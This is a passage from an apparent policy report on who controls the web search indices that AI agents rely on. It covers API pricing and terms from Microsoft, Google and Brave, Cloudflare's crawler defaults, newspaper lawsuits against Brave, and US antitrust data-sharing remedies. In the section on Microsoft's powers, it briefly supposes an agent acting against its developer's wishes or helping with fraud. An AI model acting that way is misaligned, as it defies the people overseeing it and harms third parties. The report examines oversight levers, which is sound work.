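Many websites admit Google's crawler and block others. Turley testified that publishers set permissions for each crawler separately, and that OpenAI wanted to grow quickly so that those blocking it would have a reason to let it in. A search engine that sends a site many visitors can ask for access in return, but one with few users has little to offer. An index owner could get around the blocks by hiding its crawler's identity, as the New York Times accuses Brave of doing.

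More users give Google better data, which improves its results and attracts still more users and advertisers. Google has used some of the advertising money to remain the default search engine in browsers and on phones, paying distributors over $26 billion in 2021. Mehta found that its exclusive agreements with distributors covered about half of all US searches and denied rivals the queries they needed to improve. According to Weinberg, half a dozen companies tried to match Google's scale and went out of business.

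AI has weakened some of these barriers. An index for agents doesn't need to win over browser users or sell advertisements, because developers pay for each search. Amazon can offer search to businesses that already run their agents on its cloud. Microsoft says matching pages by meaning has made Bing less dependent on click records for common queries and can find pages that older methods overlooked. Mehta thought AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than almost any traditional search firm had been in decades, because hundreds of billions of dollars were flowing into the industry.

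Crawling the web has not become much easier. Microsoft argues that an index like Bing depends on years of experience with how pages change, which ones are spam, and what publishers allow. Microsoft has an interest in saying this because it sells the product of that experience, but Cui and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after speaking to more than 30 customers of search APIs. They concluded that most companies would keep outsourcing search, because maintaining an index takes engineers away from their main product. The court's judgment requires Google to give approved competitors some information about its index, but they will still have to crawl the pages themselves.

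### How concentrated the supply is

Google, Microsoft and Brave together supply all eight Western assistants in the table, if the complaint is right about Grok and Google still serves Meta. But some assistants depend on outside suppliers more than others. Gemini and Copilot each rely on their own maker. ChatGPT and Perplexity have several sources, including their own indices, so they could still search if one supplier refused to serve them. Claude, Mistral and Grok appear to be more vulnerable to a refusal, because Brave is the only outside web index in the evidence for each of them. A court order that shut down Brave's index could disrupt all three at once.

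Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Perplexity each own both an index and an assistant. Google has also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Anthropic may be moving toward having its own index. If more AI companies build indices, there will be more suppliers, but fewer large assistants that an independent index owner could cut off.

A company that owns both the index and the model could in principle link each query to the task behind it. Control of the index also matters less in this case, because the company could stop a dangerous user of its own assistant by closing the account. If the company were careless, there would be no outside index owner to restrain it.

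Control of an index matters most for agents that run open-weight models on private machines. Their developers cannot use the indices behind Gemini and Copilot on the same terms as Google and Microsoft. They have to buy search from providers such as Brave, Amazon, Exa, Parallel, You.com, Tavily and the scrapers. This market is less concentrated than the one for large assistants, and the scrapers resell results that Google would not provide directly.

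Brave may have an unusually strong position among agents that people run on their own computers. It says that 700,000 users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent of this kind, chose its API for web search, though the figure doesn't show how many still use it. If the figure is roughly right, a company with a negligible share of human searches handles the queries of many agents that nobody else can monitor.

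## On what terms can developers get access?

Any Azure customer outside China can now apply to buy results from Bing's index, and anyone with a credit card can buy Brave's. Google sells AI answers based on its search results but has nearly stopped selling the results themselves. These terms have changed repeatedly since 2023, as Microsoft and Google raised prices, rewrote contracts and closed services that other companies' products relied on. An index owner can clearly cut off a whole class of customers. But Microsoft and Google gave commercial reasons for these changes, and Microsoft's contracts for AI search contain no clause about the dangers of autonomous agents.

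### Microsoft's price rise and warning in 2023

Until 2025, outside developers could search Bing's index from their own software through the Bing Search APIs. Microsoft announced in February 2023, the month it added OpenAI's chat technology to Bing, that prices would rise on May 1. The price of a plan called S1 went from $7 to $25 per 1,000 web searches, according to ITPro's *Microsoft hikes Bing Search API prices*. Some other prices rose from $1 to $10. Microsoft said the new prices better reflected its investments in search, as quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft to implement sharp increases to the cost of Bing Search API*.

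Microsoft charged separate prices to customers who fed Bing's results to a language model. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Bing Search APIs Price Going Up 10x* reported that these prices took effect immediately, and Microsoft's *Pricing for Bing Search APIs, with your LLM* lists them as $28 per 1,000 searches for the first million in a day and $200 per 1,000 after that. A chatbot that made 2 million searches a day would have cost its owner $228,000 a day, compared with $50,000 at the S1 rate. Investment in search doesn't explain why the second million costs about seven times as much as the first, since most sellers give discounts for volume. Microsoft may have wanted small developers, but not large rivals, to build chatbots on Bing.

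Some search engines already had licences to use Bing's results. In March 2023, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Threatens to Restrict Data From Rival AI Search Tools* reported that Microsoft had told at least two of them that using its index to feed their AI chat tools broke their contracts, and that it might end their licences. The report relied on anonymous sources and didn't identify the two customers, though it named DuckDuckGo, You.com and Neeva as search engines that used Bing and had recently launched AI features. Microsoft confirmed that it had contacted partners "who are out of compliance" but said it wanted to find a way forward with them.

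This is the clearest precedent for using an index to control AI products. Microsoft objected to what its customers did with the results, not to what they searched for. It could easily detect this use because the chatbots were public products that its own staff could try. An agent running privately would be much harder to detect.

### The closure of the Bing Search APIs

On May 12, 2025, Microsoft announced that it would shut down all existing instances of the Bing Search APIs on August 11, and it encouraged customers to move to Grounding with Bing Search. According to heise online's *Now AI agents are coming*, which cites insiders quoted by Wired, companies such as DuckDuckGo would keep long-term access while small developers would lose theirs. A Microsoft spokesperson said the closure was part of a strategy to meet growing demand for AI applications.

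The replacement cost $35 per 1,000 searches, compared with $6 to $25 for the old plans in PPC Land's (2025) comparison. It also gave developers less, since they received a model's answer with links instead of the raw results. The service worked only with Microsoft's own platform for building agents, though Microsoft says it could use some models from companies other than OpenAI if they ran on Azure.

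Developers whose agents ran elsewhere therefore lost their official way to search Bing. In *Web search for your agents with Microsoft Web IQ* (2026), Geert Baeke, a developer who had used the old APIs, objected that the replacement left little room for agents that ran on another platform.

The restriction had a safety advantage, though Microsoft didn't give this as a reason. Microsoft now hosted both the agent and the index, so it could in principle have connected a suspicious query to the task that prompted it.

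The closure also affected companies further down the supply chain. *Bing API Deprecation Impacts Tavily*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra, says that Tavily doesn't own its underlying index. When a large supplier closes an API, Tavily has to send its searches elsewhere, renegotiate prices or replace the source without disrupting its customers. This supports Brave's description of Tavily as partly a reseller. It also suggests that an index owner's decision can affect developers who have never dealt with that owner, although a reseller with a second supplier can protect them from the worst effects.

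### Bing's return as Web IQ

Microsoft began to reverse the restriction in June 2026, when it announced Web IQ, its search service for agents. At first, Microsoft only took expressions of interest and published no prices, as Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft Web IQ Gives AI Agents Bing Grounding APIs* reported. On November 17, Microsoft's *What's new with Web IQ* (2026) announced that all Azure customers could use it, at lower prices. Web searches now cost $7 per 1,000 calls, a fifth of the 2025 price of Grounding with Bing and the same as S1 searches before the 2023 rise. Fetching pages costs $1 per 1,000.

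Web IQ contains no language model, and developers can call it from any software. Someone running an open-weight model on a private machine can therefore use Bing's index again, and Microsoft sees less of the task than it did when agents had to run on its platform. The default limit is 15 searches a second per customer, or about 1.3 million a day, which would not restrain a single agent.

Microsoft is more cautious about how much of each page it provides. Web IQ normally returns passages of up to 3,000 characters per result. Customers who want whole pages, up to 500,000 characters each, must request permission through a support ticket.

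Microsoft also reserves the right to choose its customers. Its *Powering frontier AI labs, trusted by enterprises* says that businesses and individuals can use Web IQ, subject to their "intended use, Azure account history, and other conditions". Under the October 2026 version of the terms of use, customers must submit an accurate description of their proposed use before they get access, and Microsoft may refuse them at its discretion. It must approve each application separately.

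This could be a useful safety check, but the terms give no criteria for approval, and the check depends partly on what developers choose to disclose. Baeke, who set up an account before the general opening, describes three steps: creating a Web IQ resource in Azure and accepting the terms, connecting it to the Web IQ portal, and creating a key. The Azure subscription must be paid, since free credits don't work. That gives Microsoft a billing record for each customer, which may be more useful for tracing a dangerous agent than the customer's description of it.

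### Google's withdrawal from selling results

Google's public search interface, the Custom Search JSON API, takes a query and returns titles, addresses and short snippets. It costs $5 per 1,000 searches after the first 100 each day, with a maximum of 10,000 a day (Google, *Custom Search JSON API*). At 30 searches per task, the daily maximum would be enough for about 330 agent tasks. Google has already closed the API to new customers and will shut it down for everyone else on January 1, 2027.

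The API works through Programmable Search Engine, a product for adding search boxes to websites. In January 2026, Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* announced that new engines could no longer search the whole web. Since January 20, their owners have had to choose up to 50 domains to search. Older engines can keep searching the whole web until the end of 2026. heise online's *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers* says the change particularly affects niche search engines, educational institutions and non-profit organisations.

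Google described the change as a way to offer more focused products. It directs developers who need to search up to 50 domains to Vertex AI Search, a paid cloud service since renamed Agent Search. That would suit an agent that answers questions about a company's own manuals. A research agent could not use it for most of its work, because its developer can't list in advance the sites that will have the answers. For searches of the whole web, Google offers a form where developers can register their interest.

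Google may be building a replacement for selected customers. According to Parallel's *Google Custom Search API alternatives for AI agents* (2026), Google documented a Web Search Service API in September 2026 that returns results from the whole web. Every request must include a client ID tied to a partner agreement, and Google has published neither a price nor a way to apply. Parallel sells a competing service, so it has an interest in making Google look closed. If its description is right, Google can identify the partner behind every request and can refuse anyone by not signing an agreement. A rule limiting search to verified customers would require much the same controls. But Google's decision to supply Meta and refuse OpenAI suggests it would choose partners for business reasons unless a law required otherwise.

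Any developer can still buy Grounding with Google Search, which returns a written answer with citations. Brave's *Alternatives to the Google Search API* lists the price with Gemini 3 as $14 per 1,000 searches above a free allowance. The model determines the number of searches, so one question can lead to several charges. The price with Gemini 2.5 and earlier models is $35 per 1,000 prompts. Google supplies both the model and the index, as Microsoft did in 2025.

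Google and Microsoft have both moved developers from plain search results towards answers produced by their own cloud services, though Microsoft has since reversed course. Google gave its customers over 11 months to move, compared with 3 months for Bing's customers.

### Kagi's attempts to license an index

Kagi says it approached every major index owner for a licence on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. It wanted to reorder results and blend them with those from other sources, without having to show advertisements. Brave, Mojeek and Yandex were among those that agreed.

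Kagi says Microsoft's terms prohibited reordering results or merging them with other sources. Microsoft then raised its prices, and two years later it closed its search APIs. Google offered only a package that included Google's advertisements and fixed how results appeared. Kagi couldn't use it because Kagi's search engine carries no advertisements. Google's grounding service then cost $35 per 1,000 requests, which Kagi also considered too expensive for search at scale.

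This is Kagi's side of a commercial dispute, but Microsoft's current terms support part of it. Customers who use Web IQ for an ordinary search page may not reorder the results or show them on the same page as another general search engine's results. Customers also may not use Web IQ to build a competing service. So Microsoft has reopened Bing to developers, but not on the terms Kagi wanted.

Microsoft's terms restrict agents less than they restrict rival search engines. Microsoft lets a model's answer combine material from Web IQ with material from elsewhere, so a developer can have an agent search both Bing and Brave for the same task. The terms also don't stop a developer from keeping a second supplier in case Microsoft refuses service.

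### What the services charge and return

The table compares the main ways to buy search results or answers based on them. The third column gives the cost of the takeover agent's 30 searches, ignoring free allowances and the cost of running a model. The sellers or their competitors reported these prices in 2026, except for Grounding with Bing.

| Service | Price per 1,000 searches | Cost of 30 searches | What the developer receives | Who can use it |
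|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding with Bing | $35 in 2025 | $1.05 | Written answer with links | Customers building on Microsoft's platforms |
| Microsoft Web IQ | $7 | 21 cents | Passages, or whole pages with permission | Azure customers outside China, subject to intended use |
| Google Custom Search JSON API | $5 | 15 cents | Titles, addresses and snippets | Existing customers, until January 1, 2027 |
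| Grounding with Google Search | $14 with Gemini 3 | 42 cents | Written answer with citations | Google's cloud customers |
| Google Web Search Service API | Not published | Unknown | Results from the whole web | Partners with an agreement |
| Brave Search | $5 | 15 cents | Ranked results, or extracts for a model | Anyone with a credit card |
| Parallel Fast | $1 | 3 cents | Addresses and extracts | Developers who open an account |

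Even the most expensive service would charge about a dollar for the whole task. Brave and Parallel also give customers $5 of free credit every month. For Parallel Fast, that covers 5,000 searches, or more than 160 tasks like this one. An agent that a large company refuses to serve can therefore switch to a small company without paying more, although it is hard to tell from the price whether the results are as good.

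Sellers differ in what they keep about each search. Microsoft reserves the right to collect queries, the times they arrive, the results and users' IP addresses. Some sellers offer zero data retention, a contract term under which the seller does not store the customer's queries. Microsoft offers a form of this, called "Zero Query Logging", only to managed Azure customers in regulated industries. Brave offers zero data retention as an option, and Parallel includes it in its plans for large businesses. These terms protect people's privacy, but a seller that keeps no queries can't review them after an agent has done harm.

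### What developers promise Microsoft

Bing is probably the largest index whose results an ordinary developer can now buy directly, so Microsoft's contracts are worth reading closely. Microsoft has published terms for three generations of AI search. *Legal Terms for Bing Search APIs, with your LLM* (2025) covers the first, and applied to language-model customers of the old APIs. The second, Grounding with Bing, has one set of terms for enterprise products such as Azure Foundry and another for Microsoft's other products. The third is Web IQ.

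In every generation, Microsoft bans customers from training models on its results, reselling them, using them to build a competing service, or hiding where their queries come from. The other terms vary more:

| Subject | Bing Search APIs with a language model | Grounding with Bing | Web IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the use | Not required by the terms | Not required by the terms | Required for each application |
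| Storing results | Banned | Allowed only within a customer's own work, and only in enterprise products | Allowed only while the agent completes a task |
| Storing the model's answers | No separate rule | Same rule as for results | Allowed for 30 days in a user's chat history, or in internal documents |
| Microsoft's right to end access | Could withdraw language-model rights on 30 days' notice | Outside enterprise products, immediately on written notice | Can suspend for listed reasons, then terminate if the customer doesn't fix them |

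The storage rule for Web IQ is one of two provisions that deal specifically with AI agents. An agent may hold results while it completes what Microsoft calls an "Atomic Action", a single request or workflow that may take many steps, and the developer must then delete them. The takeover agent could keep its results through all 30 searches, but it couldn't save them for another assessment the following week. The analyst could keep the finished memo, with its links, as an internal document. The rule makes agents return to Microsoft for each new task, which protects Microsoft's income and gives it repeated chances to refuse service. Microsoft would find the rule hard to enforce, since it cannot see what a developer keeps on a private machine.

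The other provision limits Web IQ to "internet search experiences". The query may come from an agent working on a user's behalf, but the application must display relevant content and help the user find the sources. Read literally, this would significantly limit autonomous agents, because it would rule out any agent that searches and acts on what it finds without showing anyone the results. Microsoft probably didn't intend that, since it advertises Web IQ for agents that monitor suppliers and update business records. The rule seems more likely to be meant to keep people clicking through to publishers' websites.

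Microsoft also requires Web IQ customers to report which results their application used and which links the user followed, grouped by session. Customers must begin reporting within 60 days of starting, and each report is due within 15 minutes of the search. Not reporting is a material breach unless Microsoft has granted a waiver.

The purpose is presumably to improve ranking, as an agent that reads results on a user's behalf leaves no clicks for Bing to learn from. But the reports could also help with safety. Microsoft might be able to match the reported addresses with its own records to work out which searches came from the same session. It would then see a sequence of searches, which reveals more about a task than isolated queries. It still wouldn't see the user's instructions or what the agent did next.

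### How Microsoft can cut off a customer

Microsoft has the most freedom over customers who use Grounding with Bing outside its enterprise products. The non-enterprise version of its *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search* (2025) lets it revoke their rights without needing a reason, "at any time immediately upon written notice", and suspend them without notice for breaking the terms. The enterprise version limits a suspension to what is reasonably necessary and promises reasonable notice unless Microsoft believes it must act at once.

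Microsoft can suspend a customer's access to Web IQ for reasons that include unpaid bills, legal complaints, and a use that doesn't match the one the customer registered. The customer normally has 60 days to fix the problem before Microsoft can end its access permanently. If a customer breaks the rules on language models, Microsoft can suspend it without notice and end its access after 7 days. Microsoft can also end a customer's access after a third suspension within 12 months.

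Suppose a developer registers a tool for researching companies, then uses the same key for an agent that collects details about a firm's employees to defraud them. Microsoft could suspend the developer before the fraud succeeded, both because the use differs from the registration and because the terms ban fraud. Noticing the misuse would be difficult, since a query about a company's finance staff could come from either project.

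The terms would make it easier to trace the agent once someone reported it, because they forbid customers to share keys, open extra accounts to get around usage limits, or disguise the source of their queries. A developer planning a crime could ignore these rules, but a reseller with a business to protect would have more to lose by breaking them.

### What the terms protect

Most of the clauses protect Microsoft's income. They ban resale, competing services, and the use of saved answers to avoid paying for new searches. Customers who show search results may not put other companies' advertisements on the same page.

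Other clauses deal with copyright and publishers. A Web IQ customer must link to its sources and may display at most 200 characters from any one of them, or fewer if the website's owner sets a lower limit. If a website blocks a customer's own crawler, the customer may not use Bing's copy of that site instead. Customers must also pay any fees they legally owe to news publishers.

The remaining restrictions cover ordinary abuse. Microsoft prohibits illegal activity, exploiting children, breaking into networks, and "threatening, stalking, defaming, defrauding, degrading, victimizing or intimidating anyone". These rules already prohibit some of the harms that depend most on search, including profiling someone to stalk or defraud them. They apply whether a person or an agent does the searching.

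One clause bars customers from using the service where its failure could cause death, serious injury or severe physical damage. This would exclude a medical device that needed Bing to work safely, but not an agent that found what it was looking for and used it to hurt someone.

None of these contracts requires a developer to test an agent for dangerous behaviour, have a person approve its actions, keep a record of them, or tell Microsoft when the agent has caused harm. The contracts also don't distinguish between a model whose provider monitors it and an open-weight model whose safeguards someone has removed. Microsoft could ask about these things when it reviews a proposed use, but the terms don't require it to.

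Microsoft could still use its existing powers against a dangerous agent. The most useful is probably its right to suspend a Web IQ customer when reasonably needed to protect the security of third parties. It wouldn't have to prove that the customer meant harm, which matters if an agent has acted against its developer's wishes. "Security" may mean only computer security here, so the clause fits an agent that breaks into networks better than one that manipulates people. For other cases, Microsoft could rely on the registration requirement or write a new rule into its terms.

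Microsoft doesn't have to use these powers, so it wouldn't breach its contract with the developer by ignoring clear signs that an agent was helping someone commit a crime. The victim couldn't enforce the contract either, because the terms for Grounding with Bing outside enterprise products state that they exist solely for the benefit of Microsoft and its customer, the developer. They also require the developer to defend Microsoft against claims that its own use of the service broke the law or harmed someone else, so the developer would bear most of the cost of a dangerous agent.

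## Who decides what an index may contain?

Websites can refuse to be indexed, just as an index owner can refuse to serve a developer. Most websites let Google index them because they need the visitors it sends, and they have much less reason to let anyone else do so. Publishers and regulators are now trying to limit what index owners may do with the pages they have copied. In November 2026, four American newspapers sued Brave for selling their articles to AI companies. If the newspapers win, agents will probably have fewer indices to choose from, and more of what they read will depend on contracts between large companies.

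### How a website keeps a crawler out

A website's owner usually starts with robots.txt, which can name individual crawlers and list the pages each should avoid. Obeying it is voluntary, and the owner can't single out a crawler without knowing its name. The owner can also add a "noindex" tag to a page, which asks search engines to leave it out of their results. A page left out this way is hidden from human searchers as well as agents.

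A login or paywall doesn't rely on the crawler's cooperation. However, many newspapers let search crawlers read paywalled articles so that the articles rank in search results, according to Novaknown's *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies* (2026).

Many websites also use a network company such as Cloudflare, which receives each request before the website does and can reject it. The company can block a crawler that ignores robots.txt if it recognises the crawler. Some bots are easier to recognise because they identify themselves with a cryptographic signature.

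A site's owner can also ask for payment. Cloudflare says its customers' sites send bots the standard "Payment Required" response, code 402, over a billion times a day, though that figure doesn't show how often anyone pays. Large publishers negotiate licences instead. News/Media Alliance counted more than 145 reported deals between AI developers and copyright owners in the two years to August 2025. Amazon reportedly pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, and OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, more than $250 million over five years.

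### Why few sites refuse Google

Google sends publishers far more visitors for each page it copies than AI companies do. In figures that News/Media Alliance cited in 2025, Google's crawler took 18 pages for every visitor it sent, up from 2 in the past, while OpenAI's took 1,500 and Anthropic's took 60,000. Even though Google now sends fewer visitors per page than it once did, a newspaper could lose most of the readers who find it through search if it blocked Google's crawler. It would lose almost no readers by blocking Anthropic's.

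Google uses its main crawler for both ordinary search and AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear among its search results, so a publisher that blocks it to stay out of those answers also leaves ordinary search. Google has long offered a setting, Google-Extended, that withholds pages from its AI products outside search, such as Gemini, but it didn't cover AI features within search. OpenAI runs separate crawlers for different purposes, so a site can admit one and refuse another.

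### Britain's rules for Google

On June 3, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which requires Google to let publishers withhold their pages from its generative AI while staying in ordinary search. The CMA counts anyone who makes content available on the web as a publisher. It can set rules for Google's conduct because it decided in October 2025 that the company has "strategic market status" in search.

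The choice covers both grounding and training, including the later training known as fine-tuning. Google doesn't have to remove pages that its models have already learned from. Most of the requirement was due to take effect after six months, in early December 2026, but Google has until March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from grounding in its search features.

The CMA also barred Google from demoting a site for opting out, and from getting the withheld pages by paying someone else to crawl them. Google may still use copies of those pages in open-source datasets. Many publishers objected to this because such datasets can contain pages that their owners never agreed to share.

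The rules could affect some agents directly. The CMA's list of covered products includes Vertex AI, the cloud interface through which developers have bought grounding from Google. A British user's agent that relied on this service should therefore not receive pages whose owners have opted out. But the requirement concerns Google's own generative AI, and it doesn't obviously apply when Google supplies ordinary search results to another company, such as Meta, that feeds them to its own model.

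Many publishers wanted the CMA to go further and make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, and Cloudflare campaigned for this too. A website could then enforce its choice by blocking one crawler, instead of trusting Google to honour a setting. The CMA judged that settings and separate crawlers would work about equally well, because either way someone would have to check what Google did with the pages internally. It chose settings because they would cost less. Google's main crawler made about half of all crawler visits in May 2025, so running a second one on that scale would burden websites as well as Google.

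Publishers may not use the new choice much. Some told the CMA that they couldn't risk being left out of AI Overviews because these are now so prominent. In response, the CMA promised to watch whether publishers obtain fair payment, and to consider further measures if they don't. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), a research centre, argued in its comments on the draft rules that they don't address the causes of Google's market power.

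A second UK rule limits Google's own power to exclude sites. Google must offer a way to settle disputes with publishers it has manually removed from its index, according to the CMA's notice on fair ranking. If Google removed a site because its pages could help someone build a weapon, the owner could presumably use this process to challenge the decision.

### Cloudflare's power over what crawlers can reach

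More than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network, according to Cloudflare's *Making AI search smarter*. The company's default settings matter because many website owners never change them. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites and started testing pay per crawl, which lets sites charge crawlers for each page they take.

In July 2026, Cloudflare announced a replacement for this blanket block. The new system sorts bots into three categories (Cloudflare, 2026). Search bots copy pages into an index to answer questions later, Agent bots visit a page in real time for a particular person, and Training bots collect text to train models. A website's owner can allow each category, block it everywhere, or block it only on pages with advertisements. From September 15, the default for new sites was to allow Search bots and to block Agent and Training bots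 on pages with advertisements.

*Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* reported that Cloudflare's new default would also block crawlers from Google, Apple and Microsoft on pages with advertisements, because those crawlers serve several purposes. A personal blog post, *Cloudflare just changed the AI crawler defaults*, warned that a site owner who chose to block AI training would also block Google's search crawler, perhaps without realising it. Cloudflare promised to notify customers before the change so that they could choose other settings.

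The Decoder reported that Cloudflare is pushing bot operators to use separate crawlers for different purposes. Cloudflare is therefore using a default setting to seek a separation that the CMA declined to require. A site that keeps the default could disappear from Google, so I expect many owners to change it, which would weaken the pressure on Google.

The new default makes search indices more valuable to agents. An agent that tries to open a page with advertisements on one of these sites may get nothing, but a search crawler can copy the same page and the crawler's owner can sell the text. Suppose a company wants to stop criminals' agents from studying its staff page. It could tell Cloudflare to block Agent bots and admit Search bots, but the agents could still read much of the page in extracts bought from an index. To prevent that, the company would have to keep the page out of the index.

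Sites can now use Cloudflare's managed version of robots.txt to specify what a bot may do with a page after reading it. By default, it permits indexing and linking but not reproduction. These instructions, like the rest of robots.txt, work only if the bot's operator respects them. Cloudflare also labels some bots "Verified", which means that it has authenticated the operator and that the bot obeys robots.txt. Verified bots used to get access automatically, but now they must also belong to a category that the site allows.

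*Cloudflare tightens AI crawler controls for publishers* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the company was also changing how websites get paid, from a charge for each crawl to a charge when an AI result uses their content. Cloudflare was working on this with the search firms You.com and Ceramic.ai. Such a system needs records of which pages each answer used, and these billing records could also help someone investigate a dangerous agent.

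Cloudflare may eventually supply search itself. Cloudflare's *An AI Index for all our customers* (2025) announced a private test of a service that builds a separate index for each participating website and lets software search it. An agent would still need to know which website's index to search. Cloudflare has also started researching how to use the web traffic it handles to tell search companies when pages have changed. This could make crawling cheaper for small index owners, which lack Google's data on what people visit, but they would then depend on Cloudflare.

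### The newspapers' suits against Brave

The New York Times sued Brave in federal court in Manhattan on November 2, 2026. The Chicago Tribune, the Orlando Sentinel and the New York Daily News filed their own suit that day through the same lawyer. The newspapers allege that Brave copies their articles into its index and sells the text to AI companies without permission. Neither suit names those AI companies as defendants.

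According to Rijo (2026), in *New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers*, both complaints make the same five claims:

1. Direct copyright infringement, for the copies in Brave's index and those it delivers to others.
2. Contributory infringement, for encouraging and supplying infringement by Brave's users and AI customers.
3. Vicarious infringement, for profiting from infringement that Brave could control.
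4. Circumvention of technical protections, for a browser setting that gets around paywalls.
5. Unjust enrichment, for blocking the newspapers' advertisements while selling Brave's own.

The first three claims matter most for agents, because they concern the index and the API. The second implies that Brave's AI customers are infringing too, so a win on it could expose those customers to suits. The third could discourage safety measures, because if courts treat closer supervision of customers as evidence of control, an index owner that monitors them for dangerous behaviour might be easier to hold liable for their copying.

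The newspapers' most striking evidence is a test in which, the Times says, Brave's API returned 1,291 of the 1,295 words in one Times story. One article chosen by the plaintiff can't show how much text Brave usually returns, but it suggests that the API can sometimes replace a visit to the newspaper's website.

The newspapers also say they have no practical way to keep Brave out. They allege that Brave has never disclosed its crawler's name (Stanciuc 2026, *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave*). Brave says it crawls only pages that Google's crawler may reach, so in effect it relies on permission that publishers gave to Google. A newspaper could exclude Brave by blocking Google's crawler, but it would lose most of its search traffic.

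### Brave's defence

No judge had ruled on the claims in the new complaints by November 11. Brave had not answered the complaints in court by November 3, and Bot Mutiny's *Brave Sued by NYT, Daily News, Tribune, Sentinel* (2026) reported that it had not responded to Reuters, TechCrunch or The Verge either. But Brave had set out its position in an earlier dispute with News Corp, which demanded in February 2025 that Brave stop copying and reselling articles.

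In March 2025, Brave sued News Corp, asking a court to declare its practices lawful (Brave, 2025). It argued that indexing is fair use, the exception in US law that allows some copying without permission. Brave said that every search engine must copy pages, and that its results link to the sources and send them visitors. It also argued that a chatbot using its API merely takes the place of a person using its search engine.

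Brave dropped that case in June 2025 while the two sides negotiated, then sued again in May 2026. News Corp countersued in July. Its *Defendants’ Answer and Counterclaims* (2026) alleges that Brave walked away after the companies seemed to have reached a deal. News Corp says it objects to a hidden crawler and to the sale of longer extracts to AI companies that might otherwise buy a licence from News Corp. It does not object to an ordinary search engine that identifies its crawler and shows short extracts with links, it says.

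Brave said its snippets have at most 300 characters each and average less than 1% of the source, while News Corp complains of extracts of about 250 words. They may be describing the same thing, because Brave's API could return up to five snippets per website, and five snippets of 300 characters come to roughly 250 words.

Brave also said in 2025 that its search results never provide the full text of a page. The Times's test seems to contradict this, but Brave launched a new API for grounding in August 2025, after making that statement. If the test used the newer product, the statement could have been accurate when Brave made it and still do little to help Brave now.

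The best precedent for Brave is a 2015 appeals court ruling that Google could scan millions of books to build a searchable database, which showed searchers only short snippets. Brave has a stronger case for copying pages into its index than for selling nearly complete articles, especially since other AI companies already pay for the same journalism. A court could allow the copying but forbid the sales.

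### What would follow if the publishers won

A narrow ruling might require Brave to shorten its extracts or leave the newspapers' articles out of its API. Agents would lose some news but could still search the rest of Brave's index. They could also follow a link to an article, though the newspaper might block them or ask for payment.

A large damages award could threaten Brave's survival. The Times cites a maximum of $150,000 per article, which would come to $300 million for 2,000 articles. According to Novaknown, the newspapers put Brave's 2025 revenue at more than $100 million. Courts can award much less, but the four newspapers own millions of registered works, so Brave would have a strong reason to settle.

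Brave argues that a ruling against indexing would leave search to Google and Microsoft. That is probably too pessimistic if the court objects only to reselling long extracts, but the danger to smaller index owners is real. The New York Times (2025) has also sued Perplexity, partly over the crawlers it uses to build its index. If Brave closed or stopped selling search, the assistants that depend on it would need another supplier.

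Microsoft would face the same legal question, since its Web IQ service also sells passages from other people's pages, but it may be better protected. According to News/Media Alliance, publishers that join Bing's news search accept a licence that gives Microsoft broad rights to copy and distribute their work. Microsoft can also more easily afford to buy further rights, so a rule that made every index owner pay for news would favour the richest owners.

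Licences would also give publishers some say over which agents can read their work. A newspaper could permit an index owner to serve its articles only to named AI companies, or only to agents that identify themselves. An individual running an open-weight model on a private machine might then be unable to get the best sources at any price. Some developers would turn to scrapers instead, although Google has sued one scraper, SerpApi.

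A victory for the newspapers would do little to keep dangerous knowledge from agents. Newspapers want to control their articles because they can sell them. An agent looking for technical details of a weapon or a software flaw would mostly search scientific papers, code repositories and specialist websites. The owners of many of these sources publish for free and want as many readers as possible. They could remove a dangerous page or keep it out of search, but the newspapers' victory would give them no new reason to do so.

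## What must Google share, and with whom?

Google must share search data with approved competitors in the United States and the European Union. In the United States it must also license its live search results to them. A US court and the European Commission imposed these duties to help other companies, including AI chatbot makers, compete with Google. Both sets of rules require vetting of recipients and allow some to be excluded, but neither mentions dangerous AI. Google is challenging both in court, and its rivals have probably received very little so far.

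### The data that US rivals can get

Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. The court's *Final Judgment* (2025), which Mehta signed on December 5, sets out the remedies. It took effect on February 3, 2026, and lasts six years unless the court extends it or ends it early.

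Google must give two kinds of data to approved rivals, called Qualified Competitors. The first describes its web index. For every page, Google must disclose the address, which other pages it considers duplicates, when it first saw and last crawled the page, a spam score, and a device type. It must provide this data within 30 days of a rival's approval and charge only the marginal cost of supplying it.

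A rival would learn from the shared data which pages exist and which ones Google considers spam, both hard for a new index owner to find out. But Google doesn't have to share its copies of the pages, so the rival would still need to crawl them, and some websites would refuse to allow that.

The second kind of data records how people in the United States use Google. Google must share the user data behind two of its systems, Glue and RankEmbed. PPC Land (2026) describes Glue as a "super query log" with detailed information about searches and how users interact with the results. RankEmbed is one of Google's ranking models. Google must provide this data at least twice, and the court will set the exact number. It doesn't have to share its algorithms, ranking signals or trained language models.

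Recipients can't sell or share either kind of data without permission, and may use it only to serve people through a search engine, search advertisements or an AI product. Mehta justifies these limits on the grounds that the user data would probably contain highly sensitive information about individuals even with privacy safeguards, and that selling it for a quick profit would not help competition (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025).

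However, a recipient may use the data to improve its own search results and then sell those results. If Brave became a Qualified Competitor, it could use Google's data to decide which pages to crawl and how to rank them, and continue selling search to anyone with a credit card. This is probably the main way independent agent developers would benefit from the judgment.

### Live results for a limited time

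Google must also offer each Qualified Competitor a five-year syndication licence, which lets the competitor show Google's live results in its own product. The licence covers ranked web results, spelling corrections and other changes to the query, and content such as maps, images and video. Google can't charge more than it charges its other syndication customers. PPC Land's summary of the September 2025 remedies ruling also lists FastSearch, the faster search system that Gemini uses, but the final judgment doesn't name it.

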